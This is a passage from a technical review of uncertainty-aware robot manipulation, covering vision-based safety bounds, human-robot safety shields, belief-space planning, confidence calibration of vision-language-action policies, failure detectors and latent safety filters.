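| Planner | Car: left its tracking tube | Quadrotor: left its tracking tube | Arm: met the accuracy target |
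|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the trusted-domain checks | 90 of 150 | 61 of 150 | 79 of 100 |
| Assuming a perfect state estimate | 60 of 150 | 142 of 150 | Not tested |
| Arm held still | – | – | 7 of 100 |

The planner in the second row uses an error bound outside the region where the bound is valid. In one trial, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the image, and the estimate became much worse. The full method had no tube violations in 150 trials with each vehicle, which supports a violation rate below about 2%.

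The guarantee holds if the estimated constants, such as L, are large enough. Chou and colleagues estimated them from validation data with a method whose chosen confidence level is exact only with unlimited samples. They list other weaknesses: the planning method assumes worst-case disturbances and noiseless training data, and it must be given in advance the features of the surroundings that affect the images, such as obstacle positions. It also needs a lot of data (250,000 simulated images for the car and 62,500 for the arm).

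*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compresses features from a pretrained vision network into a few numbers and calibrates an error bound that varies with the robot's state. It optimises the path and the feedback controller together, so the robot can choose a route with more informative views. The method scaled to a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables, although that test used partial state measurements, not images. In three runs on a small wheeled robot with an onboard camera, the robot stayed inside its tubes. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trained a model to output a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter landed safely when its controller used these sets and failed to land safely without them.

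These methods do not yet cover a robot hand that has to make contact. The arm in Chou and colleagues' work already held the duck rigidly, and Leeman and colleagues assume smooth equations of motion, but the equations change abruptly at contact. According to Zhang and colleagues, a planner may need a separate proof of safety for each contact mode.

### A safety shield for people near the robot

When the danger is a collision with a person, a robot can usually stop. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* combines conformal prediction sets with a safety shield, a program that checks each motion before the robot executes it:

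1. Two cameras locate 13 joints of a person's body, and the software computes their 3D positions and covariances.
2. From the last 50 poses, a network predicts the next 10, which cover 0.4 seconds.
3. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each joint at each time step, with 99.99% coverage per sphere. The software joins the spheres into capsules that enclose the parts of the body.
4. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield considers one step of the robot's intended motion followed by a complete stop. If the robot cannot touch any capsule before it has stopped, the shield allows the step. Otherwise the robot continues with the last approved motion, which ends in a stop.

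If the robot starts from rest and the spheres are correct, it always has an approved way to stop before a collision. A sphere that misses causes harm only if the robot also hits the person, so the researchers bound the rate of dangerous failures with

failures per hour ≤ (checks per hour) × P(a sphere misses) × P(undetected collision, given a miss)

There are 900,000 checks an hour, and the chance that any sphere in a prediction misses is at most 1.3%. To estimate how often a failed prediction leads to a collision, 436 of them were replayed at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot, and four led to a collision. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in a million hours, with 99.999% confidence.

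Most of the improvement came from calibration. When the spheres were sized directly from the network's covariances, as if the errors were normally distributed, there were 24,722 collisions, compared with four with calibration. The bound on dangerous failures without calibration was 0.016 per hour, or one in about 62 hours.

The guarantee assumes that exactly one person is present, that this person moves like those in the calibration data, and that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. The test recordings all came from one person, so the 99.999% confidence does not extend to people who move differently. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk is proportional to that time, someone in the robot's path for the full hour would face 26 times the risk.

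The shield also reuses earlier predictions when an image looks unfamiliar. This reduces interruptions by 24%, but the conformal calibration does not cover reused predictions.

The experiments measured the size of the sets, which determines how often the robot has to stop, but not how much the shield slows the robot's work. The median volume was 0.09 m³, compared with 0.69 m³ for a standard model that assumes a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction. The smaller sets had a weaker bound, about six times as high as the standard model's. Using a single threshold for all the spheres in a prediction reduced the bound to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ but increased the median volume to 0.41 m³. Each prediction also takes about 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm. In the trials with a real robot, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it.

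ISO (2025) does not list machine learning among the main changes in the new edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, so a learned model that performs a safety function presumably has to be as reliable as any other component. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop has to reach performance level d by default. This level corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The shield's bound is just inside that range, but its developers say this is necessary but not sufficient, because the standards also set requirements for hardware and software faults.

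The new edition no longer requires redundant hardware. A member of the standards committee explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the committee instead agreed on a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The shield has no redundant hardware, and its bound is more than twice that limit.

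## Acting to reduce uncertainty

With a 1% limit on the chance of exceeding 10 N, the fingertip may advance only 5.7 mm towards the glass jar, and in 86% of attempts it stops before reaching the jar. The limit comes from the camera estimate's standard deviation of 4 mm, so a better motion would not help. The robot can reduce that uncertainty by taking another picture or by feeling for the glass. Belief-space planners choose actions partly for the information they will provide.

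### A second look or a slow touch

Suppose the current estimate has variance P, and a new reading has an independent error with variance W. Weighting the two by their inverse variances, as for vision and touch, gives

new variance = P − P² / (P + W)

With P = W = 16 mm², the new variance is 8 mm², which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 mm. If the combined estimate is still 10 mm, the allowed advance rises to 8.4 mm, and the finger reaches the glass in 29% of attempts instead of 14%. Reaching it in 99% of attempts would take 14 independent looks.

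If both pictures share the same error, such as the offset from a misaligned camera, the second picture does not improve the estimate. The table assumes a combined estimate of 10 mm throughout.

| Looks | True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Allowed advance | Chance of more than 10 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 mm | 4 mm | 5.7 mm | 1% |
| Two, independent errors | 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm | 8.4 mm | 1% |
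| Two, half the variance shared | 3.5 mm | 3.5 mm | 6.9 mm | 1% |
| Two, same bias, treated as independent | 4 mm | 2.8 mm | 8.4 mm | 5% |
| Two, independent, but the model halves every standard deviation | 2.8 mm | 1.4 mm | 11.7 mm | 12% |

In the last row, the second look makes the estimate more accurate, but the risk stays at 12%. A second look helps most when it changes whatever caused the first error, for example by using another camera or viewing the jar from the side.

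The other option is a guarded move, a slow straight motion that ends when a sensor detects contact. Suppose the finger moves at 20 mm/s and takes 0.1 seconds to detect the glass and stop. It overshoots by 2 mm and presses with 4 N, wherever the glass is. The camera's error now affects only where the finger slows down. To keep the chance of striking the glass at full speed to 1%, the finger has to slow down after 0.7 mm. A planner that uses the misreported camera error of 2 mm slows the finger down after 5.3 mm, and the finger hits the glass at full speed in 12% of attempts.

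### The partially observable decision problem

Choosing between looking, touching and grasping is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, give the standard definition. It consists of:

- the possible states s, actions a and observations o, with a distribution over starting states
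- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′
- an observation model O(o | s′), the probability of each observation in each state
- a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight

The robot never receives the state itself, so it has to act on its belief b. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

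b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

An attempt that makes no contact is also an observation. If the finger advances 5.7 mm without contact, the update rules out every distance below 5.7 mm. The mean distance rises from 10 to 11.0 mm, and the standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.2 mm.

A solution is a rule that assigns the best action to every belief. Finding one exactly is feasible only for small problems, because the planner has to consider every observation that might follow every action. With five actions and four possible observations per step, there are about 10 trillion possible histories after ten steps. In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, Platt, Tedrake and colleagues (2010) note that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with a limited number of steps and discrete states, actions and observations. No fast general method is known for PSPACE-complete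 problems.

### Shortcuts

Platt and colleagues simplify the problem by planning as if the robot will always receive the most likely observation. The variance formula above does not depend on the reading, so the planner can calculate how much a look will reduce the variance before taking it. The most likely reading also leaves the best guess unchanged. Each action then leads to a single predicted belief, and ordinary trajectory planners can search for a path to a belief that is both narrow and in the right place. As it moves, the robot updates its belief with the real readings and replans when the best guess drifts too far from the plan.

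This differs from assuming that the best guess is correct, which would leave the robot no reason to look. It is still an approximation, which *iX-BSP* (2021) describes as drastically reducing complexity at the expense of performance. Methods of this family plan for one outcome and then replan, which can correct a wasted movement but cannot undo damage such as a broken jar. Platt and colleagues point out that these methods do poorly when an unlikely outcome would be terrible.

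The shortcut of assuming the most likely observation also fails in some searches. If an object is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, each drawer is most likely empty, so the planner never predicts finding the object. Christoffersen and colleagues instead have the robot assume that the object is in its most likely place, plan to look there, and replan if it is absent. They prove that if every new plan is sure to check at least a fraction δ of the original possibilities, the robot needs at most about 1/δ plans. The proof requires error-free observations and an object that does not move. If the camera misses the object, the robot could permanently rule out the right drawer.

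Sampling is another shortcut that suits beliefs with several peaks. In *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping*, Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues (2011) warn that forcing a belief into a fixed form such as a normal distribution can cause large errors. *Hypothesis-based Belief Planning for Dexterous Grasping* (2019) uses many particles to track an object's pose but only a few to plan. The planner searches for a reaching motion on which the touch readings for the most likely pose would differ as much as possible from those for several sampled alternatives. If the hand then touches the object earlier or later than expected, the robot learns which pose is right.

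Robots rely heavily on replanning in longer tasks. The system in *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) makes a new plan after each observation, for example when the robot opens a drawer and finds it empty. It first tries to keep the structure of the rest of the old plan, so that the robot does not undo its progress. Garrett and colleagues tested the system in simulation and in a real kitchen.

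### Contact as a source of information

The pushing plans described earlier use contact to reduce uncertainty without sensing, an idea that is decades old. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) dropped a flat object into a tray in a random orientation and tilted the tray. The object slid into walls and corners, which sometimes reduced the number of possible orientations. For some objects, a planner found a sequence of tilts that always ended in the same orientation. In effect, contact with the walls replaced a sensor and the decisions a program would make from its readings. Erdmann and Mason report that the sequences sometimes worked when a robot arm carried them out.

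The planners in *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* apply this idea to the robot's own position. The position of an arm with inaccurate joints becomes more uncertain as the arm moves, but touching a known wall makes its distance from that wall certain again. The planners build paths from free motions, guarded moves and slides along surfaces, and represent the belief with 20 particles.

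Three of the six planners produce a fixed sequence of motions, while the other three add branches. When a motion could end in different contacts, these three sort the particles by what the robot would feel, such as which finger touches, and plan separately for each group. Each group is narrower than the whole belief. To limit the work, the planners can connect a new branch to any belief from which they already have a route to the goal.

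In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to put its tip into a recess in a wall, with 20 runs per setting and a limit of 50 minutes. All six planners did worse as the motion errors grew. At the highest error level, the three planners with fixed sequences found no plan. The three that branch on sensed contact still found some plans, but some of those plans did not cover every possible contact.

The branching approach also worked on a real arm with a soft hand, which used pressure changes in two fingers to centre itself in front of a box. Planning took about 17 minutes. The researchers then moved the box sideways without telling the robot. The plan still worked for shifts of up to 4 cm in either direction. At 6 cm, it reduced the error to about 3 cm on one side and began to fail on the other. Because the planner relies on perfect contact sensing, a missed touch would make the robot follow the wrong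 branch of the plan.

Touches are harder to plan when the object can move. Gordon, Baraki and colleagues (2025), in *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation*, note that contact can shift an unrestrained object, so the robot has to estimate the object's location as well as its shape. The choice of each touch also matters because touch data are sparse. The system in Zheng, Caddeo and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Active Object Recognition and 6D Pose Estimation from Multimodal Contact Sensing*, combines data from a gel sensor, a force sensor and the arm's motion to identify an object and its pose within a few touches.

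### Foundation models as uncertainty estimators

Belief-space planners traditionally need hand-written software to turn sensor data into a belief. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model, a large network that answers questions about images. For each fact that matters to the task, such as whether a cup is empty, the model outputs true, false or unknown. Only for facts marked unknown can the planner include an action to find out, such as looking into the cup from above. The planner assumes this action will give the answer the plan needs, and replans if it doesn't.

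Zhao and colleagues tested their system on photographs of real scenes linked by simulated actions, with ten runs per task. It succeeded in 80% of runs when it had to empty a closed drawer, and in 70% when it had to find sealed boxes and weigh them to identify the empty ones. The best system without explicit beliefs succeeded in 10% and 0% of runs on the same tasks. When everything was already visible, the new system always took the fewest steps possible, while the others took unnecessary ones. Ten runs give only rough estimates (the 95% confidence interval for the 80% result is 44% to 97%), but the gap between the systems is too large to be due to chance.

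This belief contains no probabilities, so a planner cannot use it to enforce a 1% risk limit. Its safety also depends on the model outputting "unknown" when it should. Zhao and colleagues assume perception is correct, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. If the model wrongly marks a full cup as empty, the planner has no action to check this.

### Turning a planner into a fast policy

Planning while the robot operates is slow and requires continually updating the belief. Christoffersen and colleagues instead ran a belief-space planner in a simulator and trained a network to copy its decisions from the history of images and actions. Such a network tends to continue its current task, so they gave extra weight in training to the moments when the planner switched tasks.

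In their simulated game, an agent searches several rooms for a hint that identifies one of three markers, then goes to that marker and makes a guess. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses wrongly or guesses before seeing the hint. The copied policy succeeded in over 90% of games, while policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) succeeded in at most 5%. One of those policies found the hint almost every time but did not learn to use it.

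The policy had trained on three to six rooms. Its success rate fell from 80% with eight rooms to 50% with 12 and 36% with 18. Each method had only one training run, and observations in the game contain no errors. The policy has no explicit belief, so a developer cannot check whether its uncertainty is calibrated and can only count how often it acts too soon.

### When to stop probing

*PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project by National Taiwan University and NVIDIA, studied when a robot should stop examining objects. The robot weighs an object by lifting it and comparing the arm's joint torques with those of the empty arm. It measures stiffness by squeezing the object. A language model decides whether to continue by checking whether the result of each remaining measurement could change its answer. A second step ranks the measurements using visual clues. For example, to find an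 empty can, the robot weighs the opened cans before the sealed ones.

The table gives the average number of measurements and the robot's running time in successful trials, out of ten per task.

| Task | Measure everything | Stopping rule, random order | Stopping rule and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the empty can | 4.0 (397 s) | 3.8 (368 s) | 2.0 (257 s) |
| Find the ripe avocado | 4.0 (516 s) | 4.1 (563 s) | 2.0 (300 s) |
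| Choose the base of a grocery bag | 9.2 (1,019 s) | 7.8 (853 s) | 5.5 (573 s) |

The stopping rule saved little by itself, because a robot that examines objects in random order often reaches the important ones last. With ranking, the robot matched the success rate of measuring everything on the first two tasks and exceeded it on the third.

The robot needed to measure mass because a vision-language model could not estimate it accurately enough, with or without the torque readings. The model's average error was at least 134 g, compared with 38 g for the robot's method, and the empty can was 193 g lighter than the lightest full one. But the system treats each measurement as exact. If the errors are normally distributed, a 15 g can would appear to exceed the 100 g limit for "empty" about 3% of the time. Under the ranking instructions, the robot may not weigh an object again once its mass is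 recorded. A system that included measurement error in its belief could identify a borderline reading and repeat the measurement.

### What a probe costs

An obvious objection to all this is that probing takes time and can itself do damage. In *PhysCaP*, each can the robot did not have to weigh saved about 70 seconds. Decision theory weighs this cost against the value of information:

value of a probe = (expected result of the best action after the probe) − (expected result of the best action now)

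The robot should probe only if the probe's value outweighs its drawbacks. A probe that cannot change the robot's choice has no value, and Lin and colleagues base their stopping rule on this reasoning.

A robot needs calibrated uncertainty to decide whether more information is worth gathering. Suppose a mug's hidden handle is on the left with a probability of 70%, a failed grasp wastes 60 seconds, and a second view that settles the question takes 5 seconds. Grasping immediately wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds on average, so the robot should look first. If an overconfident model assigns 95%, the robot computes an expected loss of only 3 seconds and skips the second view, although it still loses 18 seconds on average. An underconfident model makes the robot look when it shouldn't. If the true probability is 99% but the model assigns 70%, the robot uses 5 seconds on every mug to save an average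 of 0.6 seconds.

The same calculation can account for damage. If feeling for the handle knocks the mug over 2% of the time, and cleaning up takes 1,000 seconds, the touch adds an average of 20 seconds of cleanup, more than the 18 it can save. The camera is then the better choice even if it is slower than the touch. Squeezing can also harm soft objects. The *PhysCaP* robot squeezes each avocado five times, and its tests measured success, time and the number of measurements, but not bruising.

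Minimizing average loss is not enough when the task has a fixed limit on risk, because each probe uses up part of that limit. If the whole task may fail at most 1% of the time and each touch has a 0.1% chance of breaking the jar, five touches leave only 0.5% for the grasp. The required safety margin then rises from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations, so the touches must reduce the standard deviation by at least a tenth before the finger can advance farther than it could without them.

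## Robot policies that map images straight to actions

The planners described so far receive an estimate of where the object is. An end-to-end policy instead uses a single network to turn camera images and the robot's joint readings into motion commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

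A command typically has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing it. The robot executes one or a few commands, takes a new picture and runs the network again. The network may represent the position of a glass jar in its hidden layers, but it does not output that position in millimetres. A developer therefore has no position estimate to test for coverage or surround with a safety margin.

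Uncertainty can still be about the next action, measured by how widely the policy's possible commands are spread. It can also be about the task, measured by the probability that the current run will succeed, or about the situation, measured by how closely the current images and joint readings resemble the training data.

### Several good actions, or one bad one

The spread of a policy's commands can be a poor measure of whether the robot is safe. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup, and half the demonstrations pass it 50 mm to the left and half 50 mm to the right. A well-trained policy gives each route a probability of 50%, so its sideways commands have a standard deviation of 50 mm, although both routes reach the cup safely. Now suppose there is no bottle, but the cup is made of glass and appears at the wrong distance in the camera image. Every demonstration with a cup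 at that apparent distance went straight ahead, so the policy gives one command a probability of 99%, and the gripper hits the cup.

In another example, from *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026), demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves. A policy that copies them perfectly is only 50% sure of each gripper command, even though either command leads to the same outcome. The researchers conclude that developers need records of whether whole tasks succeeded, because even expert labels for every action would not be enough.

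*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) evaluates the action and the situation separately. It samples several action sequences from the policy, predicts how far each one is from what a human expert would have done, and executes the one with the smallest predicted deviation. A separate score measures how far the network's internal state is from those in normal runs, and the robot can pause when the distance is too large. The method improved action selection in simulation and on a physical robot. A conformal correction turns each predicted deviation into an upper bound, but the guarantee covers a single sampled sequence, not one selected from several for its low predicted deviation, so the optimizer's curse applies. The deviation measure also penalizes good actions that differ from the expert's, such as passing a bottle on the right when the expert went left.

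### Confidence from action probabilities

Some VLAs, such as the open-source OpenVLA, divide each of the seven numbers in an action into bins and output a probability for every bin. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen bins and treated the average as the chance that the whole task would succeed. They computed similar averages for three other models and tested 22 combinations of model and task suite on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, with 500 runs for each combination.

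The expected calibration error (ECE) before the first movement ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. It was highest for OpenVLA on a suite of long tasks, where 53% of runs succeeded. UniVLA had an ECE of 0.162 on a suite where it succeeded 97% of the time. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a stated probability cannot exceed 100%, which is only 3 points above the success rate.

ECE does not measure how well the confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), depends on both calibration and separation, and lower is better. A robot that always states the suite's average success rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). The confidence based on action probabilities scored worse than this constant in all 22 combinations. For OpenVLA on a suite with 82.8% success,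 for example, it scored 0.150, while the constant scored 0.142. The comparison favours the constant, since a robot facing a new task does not know its success rate in advance, but it shows that these probabilities provide little information about an individual run.

Zollo and Zemel also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced the ECE on that suite from 0.088 to 0.053. Correcting the confidence in each of the seven numbers separately, instead of correcting only their average, reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases. Confidence was usually most reliable about halfway through a run. It became less reliable towards the end because a policy that has already knocked over a bottle may still give its next command a high probability.

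### Confidence from internal features

Many newer VLAs, including π0 and its successor π0.5, generate continuous commands by flow matching and have no bins. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate the chance of success from the policy's internal features, the numbers in its hidden layers:

1. Every frame of the successful demonstrations gets a fixed random list of +1s and −1s. A small network learns to predict the list from the frame's features and its step number in the run.
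2. If n frames are alike, the best prediction is the average of their n lists, and the mean square of its entries is 1/n on average. One frame on its own gives 1, while 100 similar frames give 0.01. A large output therefore marks a situation that was rare in successful runs.
3. The software combines these scores over the run so far. A curve with two parameters, fitted on labelled successes and failures, converts the result into a probability.

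On LIBERO with π0.5, *VLAConf* had an ECE of 0.062. Always predicting the average success rate gave a better ECE of 0.017, although a constant prediction cannot distinguish failed runs from successful ones. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. *VLAConf* scored 87.6%, and the constant prediction scored 50%, the same as guessing.

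Timing may explain part of that result. In LIBERO, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit. If "halfway" means half of each run's length, it comes at a later step in failed runs, and *VLAConf* uses the step number. With a version of OpenVLA, removing the step number raised the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.166 during the run, but only from 0.161 to 0.169 before the run started.

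Huang and colleagues also recorded 151 runs on a real robot arm. The table compares the Brier scores with those from always predicting each task's success rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Real-robot task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
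| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant is slightly better on every task, so these runs do not show that the score can distinguish successes from failures within a task.

In simulation, the confidence was useful for requesting help. When an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the highest estimated risk, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues selected the 10% after seeing each complete run, which a working robot cannot do. Helping in 30% of runs was less effective than helping in 10%, with a success rate of 92.0%.

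A success predictor is usually trained to match the final outcome at every step. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead train each prediction to match the one a step later, and only the last to match the outcome, a method they call temporal-difference calibration. If a bottle slips halfway through a run, the low prediction just after the slip becomes the training target for the one just before it. They prove that the predictor with the lowest Brier score is the value function of reinforcement learning, which here is the expected outcome given everything that has happened so far. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate that function.

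The test used real recordings from *SAFE* (2025), which ran a version of π0 on a robot arm in 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The predictors use the policy's internal features, and "new" tasks are ones the predictors weren't trained on.

| Predictor | Brier, familiar tasks | Brier, new tasks | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 50% |
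| Network with memory, *SAFE* training | 0.220 | 0.288 | 71% | 57% |
| The same, temporal-difference training | 0.150 | 0.215 | 80% | 68% |
| Network without memory, standard training | 0.206 | 0.248 | 74% | 59% |
| The same, temporal-difference training | 0.210 | 0.229 | 62% | 51% |

Temporal-difference training clearly helped the network with memory but made the other network worse at ranking runs. On new tasks, the best Brier score is only modestly better than the score from always predicting 50%.

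### False alarms and warning times

To decide when to stop a robot, a developer needs an alarm threshold as well as a score. *SAFE* and an earlier detector, FAIL-Detect, use conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies during a run. Like the alarm for unfamiliar images, this threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate if conditions stay the same, but it does not limit missed failures.

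*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns from successes alone because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Its best-performing score uses a flow network that maps observations from successful runs to standard random noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, and an unfamiliar observation produces a vector too long to be typical noise.

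The tests covered single-task policies on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot folding towels and cleaning spills. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each setting.

At a balanced accuracy of 74%, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 52%. If each is 26% and the policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, the detector catches 74 of the 100 failures and interrupts 234 of the successes, so about three in four alarms are false. The real robot did worse when conditions changed, for example when it started with a crumpled towel. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores produced many more false alarms, sometimes for nearly every successful run. Xu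 and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky.

*SAFE* detects failures in VLAs that perform many tasks. It trains a small network on the VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs, because a new task can look unfamiliar even when the robot is succeeding. In simulation, its simpler version had an average AUROC of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. On the real robot, the figures were 87% and 64%. The conformal guarantee also weakened on new tasks, where false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks, including the real robot.

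On average, FAIL-Detect raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. In the published examples, though, the alarms coincided with visible events such as a part slipping from the gripper, which is too late to protect a fragile part. A competing method that compares 256 sampled action sequences at each step usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended, and it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for FAIL-Detect.

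*SAFE* often gave a warning before a person watching the video would have intervened. In one simulated benchmark, with thresholds set for 15% false alarms, it flagged 40% of failures right after the first time step. An alarm that early must reflect something about the starting scene or the task rather than a slip. The comparison with people also overstates how early the warnings came, because annotators marked some failures late. When a robot got stuck, they marked the failure a few seconds later, and when a run looked plausible but ran out of time, they marked it at the very end.

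### Safety filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety filter goes further than an alarm by replacing dangerous actions. A world model makes this possible without a pose estimate. It compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, called a latent state, and predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled failures such as a toppled stack, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the safety value is

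V(z) = min { ℓ(z), largest V(next z) over all actions }

If V is negative, the model predicts that no sequence of actions can avoid a failure. The filter lets the policy's action through if the predicted next state has a value above a small margin. Otherwise, it replaces the policy's action with the one that has the highest value.

The world model may be wrong about states missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car whose training data never included one of two forbidden zones. When the planned path entered that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on the prediction would have allowed the path.

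Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement u, after removing the part due to noise. It then replaces the safety score with

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. A prediction whose disagreement exceeds the threshold ε therefore counts as a failure, and the filter steers away from it several steps ahead. Held-out runs set ε by conformal prediction, which again limits only false alarms.

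In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not removed from u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

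UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter. Separating model uncertainty from noise matters, as the last row shows. When the ensemble's disagreement included noise, failures fell only slightly further, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of runs.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to remove a block from a tower and place it on top. They replayed 50 recorded sequences that had collapsed the tower, and fewer ended in failure with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. The world model had learned from 720 real runs, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues say the method does not guarantee zero failures, because a prediction can be familiar and still wrong.

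Two papers address such errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes. It uses the errors to update an uncertainty set during the run and judges safety by the worst state in the set. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains the filter against disturbances to the model's predictions and includes a simulated block-pouring task.

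A filter can also only tell apart states that the encoder, the network that compresses the images, maps to different latent states, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) emphasises. A rigid finger pressing on a jar with 2 N of force may look the same as one pressing with 20 N. If the encoder receives only images and joint readings, the filter may give both the same safety value, however well the developer has calibrated its threshold.

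### Does an end-to-end policy need explicit uncertainty?

One position is that broad training and fast feedback make explicit uncertainty unnecessary. A policy that takes a new picture after every few commands can correct an error before it grows, and its training demonstrations can include recoveries from mistakes. For an object such as a crumpled towel, a pose estimate may not be possible, because six numbers for position and orientation cannot describe its shape. The earlier experiments on touch-guided insertion and force control also support this position.

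Broad training has not eliminated failures, however. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% for VLAs on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Those models were released by early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a robot can't determine from a higher average success rate which of its runs are about to fail.

The opposing position is that a success score cannot replace a bound on force or distance. Suppose two policies each predict a 95% chance of putting a jar on a shelf, and each succeeds in 95% of runs. The first fails by missing the jar, and the second fails by pressing on it with 30 N. Both are equally well calibrated, but only the second breaks jars. A run can also count as a success even if the gripper exceeded the jar's 10 N limit while placing it. Zollo and Zemel themselves warn that a well-calibrated policy may still violate physical safety constraints.

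The two positions are compatible if developers label each test run by whether the peak force exceeded 10 N and train the same kinds of predictor on those labels. The predictors would then estimate the probability of excessive force, which a planner or supervisor could compare with a risk limit, although confirming a very low risk would still take thousands of runs. The detectors and confidence methods above used task success as the label, so their results are not evidence about excessive force.

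Reaction time is another limit. *VLAConf* takes about 165 milliseconds per estimate with π0.5. A finger moving at 100 mm/s travels 16.5 mm in that time, and at 2 N per mm it could press on the jar with 33 N before the next estimate arrived. *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond of computation, but it also has to wait for the policy to process a new image. Lyu and colleagues describe their monitor as a complement to low-level safety controllers, which operate closer to the motors and can enforce the speed and force limits mentioned earlier.

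For contact-rich tasks, the evidence supports using these scores to decide when to pause, ask for help or try again, especially on tasks that resemble the training data, but not using them as the only protection for a fragile object. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, similarly says that learned safety layers improve the regulation of force and contact but lack strict analytic guarantees.

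Touch input could supply some of the missing information, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or sound to detect failures sooner. *TacForeSight* (2026) uses fast force readings from the wrist to predict how touch signals will change over the next moments. It predicts them in a compressed form, which takes less computation than predicting full touch images. The policy uses the prediction to adjust its motion before the contact changes. A safety filter could use such predictions to distinguish a light touch from a dangerous one, if a developer had tested how often the predicted force was too low.
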